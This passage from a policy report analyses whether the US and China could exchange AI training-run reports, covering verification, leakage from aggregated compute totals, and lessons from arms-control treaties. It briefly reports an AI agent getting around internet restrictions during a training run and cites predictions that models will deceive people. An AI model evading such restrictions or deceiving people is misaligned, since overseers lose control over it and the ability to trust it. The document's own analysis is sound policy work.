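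Better monitoring could make agreement harder. AI can find an undeclared training run in a mass of data, but it can also work out a lab's schedule or a country's spare capacity from reports that look harmless today. A government that fears this will disclose less. Its rival will then be less certain and ask for more, which will make the first government even more reluctant. Stored data makes this worse, because a government has to consider what future systems might infer from it.

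Technical advances can't settle how much certainty is enough. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismology couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and neither number came from it. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests. An opponent of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that the agreement was useless.

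Daley proposes that monitoring should separate the answer to whether a state is complying from all other information, and let the inspected state check what the other side has collected and kept. He calls this filterability, and admits that nobody has shown it would work against a determined state.

Daley's agreement also depends on advance notice of training runs. An agreement that capped compute could largely do without this notice, but Daley's has no cap. Instead, each side gives notice of its own runs in return for notice of the other's. This exchange suits a country that fears a surprise more than it values its secrets. Daley acknowledges that a country would have little reason to join if it expected its lead in AI to become permanent.

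## Whether the United States and China would both refuse

As far as the public record shows, nobody has formally proposed that the United States and China exchange training-run reports, so the claim that both would refuse is a prediction. The main evidence for it is what each country would have to reveal. The diplomacy of 2026 is also evidence, because the two governments spent much of the year working out what they were willing to tell each other about AI.

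Either country could prevent an exchange by refusing, but the two might refuse for different reasons. If Washington mainly wanted to hide compute totals and Beijing mainly wanted to hide its chips, they might still agree on a report that left out both.

### What each country would give up

In an exchange, each side receives what the other gives up. Neither government has said what it would least like to reveal, so the last column of the table is an inference from how labs publish their work and buy their chips.

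| Information | What American reports would give China | What Chinese reports would give the United States | Who probably gives up more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Compute totals for closed models | Signs that training exceeds the known chip supply; the real speed of Chinese chips | The United States on totals, China on chips |
| Timing | When labs finish models that they hold back | Delays due to scarce or unreliable chips | The United States |
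| Customers | How each lab divides its work among providers and sites | Who owns the companies that rent abroad; which labs train on Chinese chips | China |
| Algorithmic progress | How efficiently labs train models whose methods are secret | Little about labs that publish their methods, more about unreleased models | The United States |

American labs mostly keep their training details private, so a report on one of their models would often give Chinese analysts their first reliable figure for its training compute, which would improve their estimate of the lab's efficiency. Washington would have learned much less from a report on DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek had already published the main figures. But DeepSeek is unusually open, and any Chinese lab that publishes such figures can stop.

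Chinese labs have more to fear from questions about hardware. DeepSeek could be open about using H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules, but a lab that trained on smuggled B200s could not be open about its chips.

Reports could also show how well China's own chips work. Suppose a lab reports a run of 10^25 FLOP that took 20 million chip-hours on a Huawei processor. An American analyst could calculate the average speed of each chip:

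10^25 / (20 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 1.4 × 10^14 operations per second

DeepSeek got about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second from each H800, so the Huawei chip would have done roughly 40% as much useful work. The maker's stated peak speed doesn't reflect this gap because it leaves out software problems and slow connections between chips.

American officials could use that number immediately. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump said on November 20 that he wanted only older chips to go to China, but warned that China would make its own if the United States refused to sell. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favors sales, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish. Evidence that Huawei's chips trained models slowly would suggest that export controls were working and could persuade Trump to tighten them. Lutnick's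 case for sales would be stronger if the evidence showed that Huawei's chips were nearly as good as Nvidia's, but that might also alarm officials who thought China was further behind.

Beijing would therefore have some reason to reveal good results and hide bad ones. Washington would know this, and might take a refusal to report chip performance as a sign that the chips performed poorly.

### What the two governments have agreed

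Formal talks on AI began under President Biden. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, traces them to a summit in San Francisco in 2023, which led to a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

At the Geneva meeting, American officials complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials objected to restrictions on AI chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Official talks then lapsed for two years. They resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with President Xi Jinping to start a new dialogue. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, according to the newsletter aisafetychina's *China-US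 launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

At their September summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two governments' statements and finds them similar, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI".

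Governments would use the channel when something had gone wrong, and the dialogue is for exchanging views. Neither is an exchange of training data. The governments had not said publicly what counted as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times wondered whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

It isn't clear whether the channel is running yet. Kevin Rudd, global president of the Asia Society, told Chinese state television around the start of October that he understood it was. But in November The Straits Times still expected Trump and Xi to try to bring the hotline "closer to fruition" at their next meeting.

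Bessent came closer to discussing training-run reports in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Test results were among the topics in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 draft, but a testing method reveals much less than a result. American officials could explain how they test whether a model can break into a computer network without revealing how well any American model does it. Bessent also told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

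Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

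Trump and Xi differed less sharply than the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests. Trump objected to global rules, which leaves room for an arrangement between two countries. Xi asked for coordination but didn't offer any information about Chinese labs. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's account of the meeting includes a call for cooperation from Trump as well, but no specific safety mechanism.

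Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ found no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

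So far the two governments have accepted only measures that reveal few secrets. A country can promise to keep humans in charge, describe a testing method or warn of an accident without disclosing how much compute its best lab has used.

Two American specialists doubt that they will go much further. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told VOA that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He argues that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan also suggested that Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident in America's lead. If that is right, a Chinese report showing that the lead was small could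 make Trump less willing to continue.

### Liu Chong and other Chinese views

The Chinese proposal that covers training in the most detail comes from Liu Chong, who heads a center on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). CICIR has links to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, so Liu's ideas are probably acceptable to at least some security officials, although they are not government policy.

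Liu published his proposal soon after the September summit. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean news report based on the South China Morning Post's coverage, summarizes it. He wants the two countries to develop a common language for AI risks before attempting comprehensive rules. They would not need to adopt the same industrial policies or share core technologies and model parameters.

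This rules out less than it might seem to, because a thin training-run report doesn't include a model's parameters. Liu's exception for core technologies could cover a lab's training methods, and Chinese officials might stretch it to cover the performance of domestic chips. The summary of his article doesn't mention a position on compute totals or the dates of training runs.

Some of what Liu does want would be hard to achieve without such information. He proposes common standards for when an AI system's autonomy becomes dangerous, which behavior counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training. The two governments could write a standard for stopping without exchanging any data, but to know whether a lab had followed it, they would need some record of when the lab stopped training.

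Liu also thinks American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, because so many of their best models are closed. An American negotiator could reply that Chinese labs should start by disclosing their chips. Each side finds it easiest to ask the other for the kind of information that it has least reason to hide itself.

Other Chinese experts favor similarly narrow cooperation. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, proposes that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and hold joint exercises on extreme risks. Li also suggests that China could share its experience of regulating algorithms and AI agents, and the United States its experience of deploying frontier models safely. In *劉麗娜：AI或成中美元首會晤核心議題*, Liu Lina of Renmin University says a basic arrangement to warn each other of risks would take few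 resources and be uncontroversial, but she argues that American chip controls are weakening the basis for negotiation.

Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, is more suspicious. He told a security forum in Beijing in September that the United States hoped to use AI talks to delay China's progress and that China had to be very careful, according to UDN's *陸學者：美欲AI對話 拖延中國發展*. He still thought the two countries should consider setting some rules because, by his estimate, they together have 90% of the world's AI capability.

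Wu's suspicion applies especially to reports that support a slowdown. If China stopped its largest runs while American labs kept a lead, reports would let Washington confirm the stop. Beijing would want equally good evidence about American labs, and perhaps relief from the chip controls, before it agreed.

### Cheating and shared danger

Distrust is just as strong in the United States. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* treats mutual distrust as a central obstacle and quotes a warning that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". An American who expects Beijing to cheat can point to smuggled chips, Chinese customers that hide behind shell companies, and accusations that Chinese labs copied American models. If China falsified its reports and the United States didn't, the exchange would reveal only American secrets.

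Smuggling shows that Chinese companies will work hard to get chips, but it is weaker evidence that the Chinese government would violate an agreement it had signed, because smugglers break American rules that China never accepted. It also suggests that Chinese labs would have something to hide from the start, since a lab that already owned smuggled chips would have to leave them out of its first report or admit to having them.

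Some simple arithmetic shows how distrust can outweigh the benefits of an exchange. A state should accept if:

q × G + A > L

G is the value the other side's reports would have if they were entirely reliable, and q is the share of that value that remains after the reader allows for doubts about them. A is the value of the agreement that the exchange makes possible. L is the harm from handing over the state's own reports.

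Suppose full reports from American labs would benefit China by 8 units and harm the United States by 8, while full reports from Chinese labs would benefit the United States by 6 and harm China by 6. In a narrower exchange, each side would give the other information worth 2 units. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the judgment that American labs have somewhat more to lose.

| Exchange | United States | China |
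|---|---|---|
| Full reports, half trusted, agreement worth 3 | 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6, below 8: refuses | 0.5 × 8 + 3 = 7, above 6: accepts |
| Full reports, half trusted, agreement worth 6 | 0.5 × 6 + 6 = 9, above 8: accepts | 0.5 × 8 + 6 = 10, above 6: accepts |
| Narrow reports, half trusted, agreement worth 1.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 = 2.5, above 2: accepts | 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 = 2.5, above 2: accepts |
| Narrow reports, no trust, agreement worth nothing | 0, below 2: refuses | 0, below 2: refuses |

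An exchange can fail because only one country refuses, as the United States does in the first row. An exchange of narrower reports can succeed even when the agreement they support is worth half as much. But if neither government believes the other's reports or expects it to keep the agreement, removing fields won't help unless every field is removed, which leaves nothing to exchange.

The second row gives the argument that a shared danger could change both positions. If both governments came to see uncontrolled AI as a serious threat, an agreement that reduced it would be worth more to each of them and could justify giving up more secrets. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made a version of this argument to Chinese television. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against nuclear war at the height of their rivalry, and that no country wants AI to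 take over.

Several writers believe the two countries can already act on that common interest. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and share AI research, partly to make slower development possible.

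Prominent Chinese figures have also warned about extreme risks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao predicting that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. It also quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. In November, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the researcher Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

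But the *Qiushi* article didn't call for slower development, and it may represent only the journal's view. The American government is no closer to a common position. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but Trump had just described the technology as "almost completely good".

Fear of a common danger doesn't necessarily lead to an exchange of data, either. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers, and by August 1963 they had a direct line between Moscow and Washington, but it carried messages between leaders, not figures about weapons. The treaty that stationed American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory came 24 years after the hotline. The incident channel agreed in September resembles the hotline much more than the treaty.

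### Legal barriers

The law would probably be a smaller obstacle than distrust. In the United States, the Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of information companies submit under it, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. American labs would have good reason to sue if the government sent their reports to China without clear permission from Congress.

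China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The country's state secrets law can also cover scientific and technological information, which might include the performance of domestic chips. A Chinese lab that answered an American agency's questions without government approval could break either law.

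These laws mainly prevent companies and individual officials from disclosing information on their own. Chinese authorities could approve an exchange, and Congress or a treaty could authorize American officials to take part. An unwilling government could still cite the laws as its reason for refusing.

The United States also lacks a routine system for collecting the reports. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could notify each other of serious incidents, each would need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report them. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold. The same applies to training runs. An administration hostile to AI regulation might not want to require reports from American companies even if it trusted Beijing.

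### Equal categories and unequal value

Negotiators like symmetric disclosure because it looks fair. The New START nuclear treaty required the United States and Russia to share the same categories of data, even though they had different numbers of missiles and bombers. That worked partly because the two arsenals were similar. But American AI secrets are mostly about how labs train their models, while many of China's most sensitive ones are about hardware.

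If reports gave chip types but not compute totals, Chinese labs would therefore lose much more than American labs, even though the same rule applied to both. American labs would name Nvidia, Google or Amazon chips that they already discuss in public, while Chinese labs might have to admit to using smuggled processors. If reports gave compute totals but not chip types, American labs would lose more.

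The choice of threshold has a similar effect. Suppose, for illustration, that American labs carry out 12 runs above 10^26 FLOP in a year and Chinese labs carry out three. The United States would hand over four times as many reports as China. If the threshold fell to 10^25 and the numbers rose to 30 and 20, it would hand over one and a half times as many. A country with more chips will usually prefer a lower threshold if it wants both sides to file similar numbers of reports. China might object that a low threshold would expose its smaller labs, which would otherwise report nothing.

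The two countries could instead trade different kinds of information. The United States might provide compute totals in return for information about Chinese chips, if each thought the bargain was fair. Such a deal would be hard to defend in public, because American politicians would see it as giving secrets to Beijing and Chinese officials would see it as helping Washington improve its export controls.

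Export controls complicate even a much smaller deal. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two governments to keep export controls out of the talks and discuss only technical best practices. Any report that covers chips would bring export controls back into the talks. China could ask the United States not to use the reports for enforcement, but it could not confirm that American officials had ignored what they read.

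That concern was real in November. The United States tightened its rules on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The two leaders still met warmly, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they would draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. They can evidently talk about AI safety during a dispute over chips, but Beijing might still refuse to give Washington data that could help the United States win that dispute.

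### Which narrower exchange each might accept

The public statements of 2026 give a rough guide to which exchanges each side would consider.

| Exchange | Sign of American interest | Sign of Chinese interest | What it would reveal about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Agreement in September | Agreement in September | Possibly the lab and date, if the incident began during training |
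| Testing methods | Bessent's speech | Li Yan's proposal to share experience | Nothing about a particular run |
| Standards for slowing or stopping training | Perhaps Trump's "joint guardrails" | Liu Chong's proposal | Nothing, unless labs report whether they followed them |
| Times when large runs stop and restart | None found | None found | Timing, and possibly the identity of the lab |
| Compute totals | None found | None found | Scale and, for released models, efficiency |

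Methods, definitions and incident notices look acceptable to both governments. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum modeled partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if officials meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and see some practical value in them.

Incident notices are the reports most likely to lead to some exchange of information about training. OpenAI's September pause came after an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run. Suppose a similar agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, warns that it isn't clear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

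A useful notice would have to state that the agent came from a training run and when the lab stopped the run, and it might also name the lab. Beijing would then have part of a training-run report. It would also want to know when training resumed, but it wouldn't need the run's compute total, the model's weights or the data center's security arrangements.

The United States could accept an exchange of incident notices more easily than an exchange of compute totals, because American companies often disclose incidents themselves. China could take part without naming the chips involved. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful even in periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. A government would probably stop receiving notices if it used one to choose a sanctions target.

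## Whether aggregated reports would hide individual labs

Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any public interest in exchanging compute totals for single runs, but a national total might be easier to accept. In an aggregated report, each government would tell the other how much computation its country's labs together had used for large training runs in a quarter, without naming any lab. In theory, that total is enough to check a cap on a country's training.

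Statistical offices know well that a total can reveal a single company's figure, because they publish totals for industries that a few companies dominate. If a region has one mining company, the region's mining turnover is that company's turnover. If it has two, each can subtract its own turnover from the total to find the other's. Offices therefore usually require at least three companies behind a published figure. But even 50 may not be enough if one is far bigger than the rest, because the total is then close to that company's figure.

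### The p% rule

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European statistical offices, recommends a test called the p% rule. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe to publish when:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

The rule assumes that the second-largest company is best placed to estimate the largest company's figure. The second-largest company subtracts its own figure from the total, which leaves the largest company's figure plus everyone else's. If the others' figures are small, the result is close to the largest company's figure.

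Suppose Labs A to E use 60, 30, 5, 3 and 2 units of training compute, respectively. The three smallest labs use 10 units combined. With p set at 20, they would have to use at least 12, which is 20% of Lab A's compute, so the total of 100 is unsafe to publish. Lab B can subtract its own 30 units from the total and conclude that Lab A used at most 70, which is only 17% too high.

With p at 15, the same total would pass, because the remainder would only have to reach 9. Hundepool and colleagues insist that offices keep p secret, and this example shows why. If Lab B knew that p was 15, it could infer from the published total that the remainder was at least 15% of Lab A's figure. It could then calculate that Lab A had used at most 70 / 1.15 = 60.9 units, very close to the true figure of 60. Two governments that had negotiated the rule would both know p, so they couldn't rely on its secrecy.

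A total can also look safer than it is when a lab reports through several subsidiaries. If Lab A reported through three subsidiaries with 20 units each, the two largest reporters would be Lab B with 30 units and one subsidiary with 20. The remainder would be 50 units, so the total would easily pass the rule even though Lab A was just as exposed as before. Offices therefore add up each parent company's figures before applying the rule.

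One lab's voluntary disclosure could also expose another lab. If Lab A announced its 60 units, readers could subtract them from the total and learn that the other four labs used 40 between them. Lab B used 30 of those 40, so Lab A's announcement would expose Lab B. This could easily happen, because OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centers it uses. A cloud company that served Labs B to E could work out Lab A's exact figure without any announcement, by subtracting its four customers' usage from the total.

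### A rival state with its own estimates

A rival government doesn't know Lab B's figure exactly, but it may have estimates for every lab. Suppose its analysts think that Lab B used between 27 and 33 units and that the three smallest labs together used between 5 and 15. Given an exact total of 100, they can calculate that Lab A used between 100 − 33 − 15 = 52 and 100 − 27 − 5 = 68 units. If they had previously thought it used between 40 and 90, the total has narrowed their range by more than half. Their upper limit of 68 is also closer to the truth than Lab B's limit of 70, even though Lab B knows its own figure exactly.

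Statistical offices have a stricter version of the rule, the (p, q) rule, for cases where a reader can estimate the smaller contributions to within q%. The remainder must then be at least p/q times the largest contribution. If p is 20 and q is 50, the remainder must be at least 24 units instead of 12.

Real estimates are less precise than the ones in this example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five American developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows how much an exact total for all five would narrow each range if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve.

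| Developer | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Narrowing from an exact total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 27% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 8% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 11% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Under 1% |

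A capacity total would therefore reveal fairly little about any one lab. It would also pass the p% rule, since the three smaller developers together have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents and the rule with p at 20 requires only 350,000. A government with better intelligence than Epoch AI's would learn more from the total about the labs it was still unsure of.

Totals for large training runs are riskier because few runs finish in any quarter. All five developers use their chips every day, but perhaps only one completes a very large run between January and March. If that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and all other reportable runs added up to 10^26, the national total would be 6 × 10^26, only 20% above the size of the run it was supposed to hide.

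### Subtracting one total from another

Readers can often work out an unpublished figure from several published totals. In an example from Hundepool and colleagues, a statistical office publishes the total value of an industry's goods, €56,600 million, and the values for two of its three branches, €47,600 million and €8,002 million. It withholds the third branch's figure to protect a company, but anyone can find by subtraction that it is €998 million. To prevent this, the office has to withhold a second branch's figure as well.

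The same thing could happen if Washington gave Beijing a national total for training while state regulators published totals for Texas and Virginia. Beijing could subtract the state totals from the national one, and the remainder might belong to a single lab that trained in Tennessee. To prevent this, Washington would have to check its report against everything that other authorities and companies had published.

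Subtraction also works over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an Amazon campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's own AI chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. The press widely reports that Amazon built the campus for Anthropic. At 35% utilization and 16-bit precision, those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

Suppose the American total for large runs rose from 2.0 × 10^27 to 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in the quarter when such a campus opened, and satellite images showed no other large site opening. Analysts in Beijing would attribute most of the extra 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to Anthropic, even though the report named no labs. They would also learn that Anthropic was using nearly the whole campus for training, which they could not tell from photographs.

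They could still get it wrong, because other labs might have increased their training at existing sites. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* finds that Anthropic's spending on compute increases about fourfold each year. If every lab's training grew at that rate, the national total would rise by 41% in a quarter without any unusual event. That growth would account for about 0.8 × 10^27 of the increase and leave only 0.4 × 10^27 for the campus.

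The lab using a site can also change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who hadn't heard of the deal would have attributed Anthropic's work there to xAI.

A pause, like a new data center, could reveal one lab's share of the national total. If OpenAI announced that it had stopped all its large runs and the total fell the same week, the size of the fall would show how much OpenAI normally used. A two-week pause would be hard to see in a quarterly total, because it would cover only 15% of the quarter, but it would show clearly in the weekly totals that governments would need to enforce a slowdown.

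### What the remedies cost

Governments could make totals reveal less about individual labs by covering more companies, giving ranges, rounding, adding random errors or reporting only the number of large runs. Each method might also hide a violation. To compare them, suppose an agreement limits a country to 120 units of training per quarter, and its government applies each method honestly. In one quarter, the five labs use 100 units, as before. In the next, Lab A grows from 60 to 85 units, which raises the country's total to 125 and breaks the limit.

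| What the report gives | When the true total is 100 | When the true total is 125 | Does the breach show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 100 | 125 | Yes |
| Total for a wider group, with 100 units of other computing | 200 | 225 | Not reliably |
| Band, with edges at 80 and 120 | 80 to 120 | Above 120 | Yes |
| Total rounded to the nearest 20 | 100 | 120 | No |
| Total with noise that hides a whole lab | 41% chance of a figure above 120 | 52% chance of a figure above 120 | Barely |
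| Total with noise that hides 10 units | 7% chance of a figure above 120 | 70% chance of a figure above 120 | Usually |
| Number of large runs | 6 | 6, if Lab A makes its runs bigger | No |

A wider group could include plenty of other computing. Epoch AI thinks the five developers in the earlier table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran advertising systems, open models and smaller companies' products. With another 100 units from many small users in the total, Lab B could conclude only that Lab A used at most 170 units. But the limit doesn't cover this other computing, and a rise from 200 to 225 could mean that an advertising company had used more compute.

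Collecting the totals from compute providers instead of labs wouldn't necessarily hide individual labs better. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, so a total for providers would also depend on a few companies. The United States could instead report a joint total with allies such as Japan and Britain. That would hide American labs better, but if the total were too high, China wouldn't know which country had broken the limit.

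A band hides Lab A much better than an exact total. If the report gives the total only as between 80 and 120 units, analysts who have estimated the other four labs can calculate that Lab A used between 32 and 88. They already believed it was between 40 and 90, so they learn almost nothing. An honest report would still reveal a breach, because the top of the band is the limit.

Hundepool and colleagues discuss publishing ranges instead of exact figures, but note that statistical offices haven't adopted the method, partly because most users want actual figures. A government checking a limit doesn't need them. The main weakness of ranges is that they reveal more when a total crosses a boundary. If the report moved from "40 to 80" to "80 to 120" in the quarter when a known site opened, readers would learn that the total had been near 80 and could start subtracting again.

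Rounding to the nearest 20 also produces ranges, but their edges fall at 90, 110 and 130, so a total of 125 looks the same as a total of exactly 120. Negotiators could fix this by moving the limit to 110 or 130, so that rounding works like any other set of bands.

Random noise offers something the other methods don't, which is a mathematical guarantee known as differential privacy. It limits how much any one lab's data can change the probability of any published result. A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. When ε is 1, including or leaving out a lab can make a result at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely. A common way to achieve this is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, for which:

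average size of the noise = the most that one lab could add to the total / ε

In a census of millions of people, each person adds so little that the noise needed to hide any one of them barely changes the total. In this example, a single lab might use as much as 100 units, so the average error would be as large as the total itself. Readers would see a figure above 120 in 52% of quarters with a breach and 41% of quarters without one, too small a difference for the figure to be useful evidence of a breach.

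Governments could choose to hide only differences of up to 10 units in a lab's compute, which would cut the average error to 10 units and usually make the breach visible. But the guarantee weakens quickly for larger differences. Lab A differs by 60 units from a lab that did no training, so the factor of e becomes e^6, or about 400, and the reports could reveal that Lab A was a major developer.

Repeated reports also weaken the guarantee, because readers can average out the errors. Four quarterly reports, each with an ε of 1, give a combined ε of 4 for the year. Noise also gives a government an excuse for false reports. If it reported 110 units and inspectors later found evidence of 125, it could blame the random draw, unless the two sides had agreed on a way to check how it generated the noise.

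### When the limit applies to single runs

None of these totals could be used to enforce a cap on single runs. If the cap were 30 units, a national total of 100 wouldn't show whether Lab A had done one run of 60 or two of 30. Reporting the number of runs as well would prove a violation only if the average run exceeded the cap. If three runs totaled 100 units, the average would be about 33, so at least one run must have exceeded the cap. If there were four runs, the average would be only 25, but one run could still have used 60.

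A better report for this kind of agreement is the number of runs above the cap. If every lab complies, the count is zero, and a rival learns only that the country claims to be complying. If the agreement allows large runs and uses the count only to monitor them, a count of one can still identify a lab that has announced its run.

### Why the Chemical Weapons Convention collects both

The discussion so far has assumed that the reporting government is honest. A government that had broken the limit would more likely report 115 units than 125, and a rival would find it hard to prove the report false. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect satellites and spies to reveal only the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power. Inspectors could find out more, but they would need to know which sites to visit, and a national total doesn't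 tell them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses a similar problem. Some substances that companies use to make ordinary products could also help someone make a weapon. The treaty lists many of them in Schedule 2 and lets companies keep using them under supervision. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires two kinds of declaration about them.

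Each year, a government must declare the national totals of each Schedule 2 chemical produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and break down the imports and exports by country. It also declares each plant site that handles more than a set amount, which ranges from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne depending on the chemical. A site's declaration covers its owner and address, each plant's activities and production capacity, how much of the chemical the site handled in the past year, and how much it expects to handle in the next.

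The annex doesn't explain why it requires both national totals and site declarations, but they clearly have different uses. National totals let the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), compare one country's declared exports with another's declared imports. A gap between them could mean that a shipment had gone missing, even if every plant's figures looked normal. Inspectors use the site declarations to learn where to go and what they should find. At the larger sites, they can check production records against the declared amounts, take samples, and look for chemicals that shouldn't be there.

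The treaty also gives inspectors more information than it gives rival governments. Other governments can ask for a list of the declared sites, with their owners, addresses, main activities and chemicals. The list leaves out each plant's production capacity and the amounts the site handled or plans to handle, except for sites that once made chemicals for weapons. The inspectorate knows a company's production plans, but a foreign competitor can't get them by asking its government to request the list.

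An AI agreement could divide its reports in the same way. The rival government would be told which band the national total fell in and perhaps be given a list of large data centers, most of which it could already find by satellite. Inspectors would receive the number of operations each site had used for training, and could visit a few sites to compare those figures with the chips' records. They would also be the only outsiders to receive any plans for future runs.

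National totals for AI could also include computing rented across borders. Japan could declare how much capacity its providers had rented to Chinese companies, and China could declare how much its companies had rented in Japan. If the two figures differed, inspectors would know to ask why. This would work only if the countries where Chinese labs rent chips joined the agreement.

The chemical model would protect AI labs less well than chemical companies in one respect. Leaving a plant's capacity off the list protects a chemical company because outsiders can't easily judge it from the street. But they can estimate a data center's capacity from its cooling equipment, and the owner's name may identify the lab. A rival could combine the list with the national total to estimate how much training each lab was doing, so the total would have to be given as a range, even though inspectors would have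 exact figures.

Inspectors of AI sites might also have to visit smaller ones. Under the treaty, they can inspect a Schedule 2 site only if it handles at least ten times the amount that requires a declaration. Suppose an AI agreement used the same ratio, requiring declarations from sites with at least 10,000 H100s and allowing inspections only at sites with at least 100,000. A site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so a lab could break a cap of 10^26 by spreading one run over four sites that nobody was allowed to inspect. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that labs will be able to train across several data centers with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, inspectors would need access to sites far smaller than the cap suggests, and would hold detailed records on many more sites.

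## Whether delayed or sealed reports would lose their intelligence value

Bands and national totals protect labs by leaving out details. Governments could instead include the details but delay each report by some months, or seal it so that a rival knows a record exists but can't read it. A delay helps only if the information loses value with time, and some kinds lose value much faster than others.

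### How quickly reports go out of date

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A typical frontier run therefore becomes about 2.2 times as large (the square root of five) in six months, so a six-month-old report would understate the compute used in a current run by about that factor.

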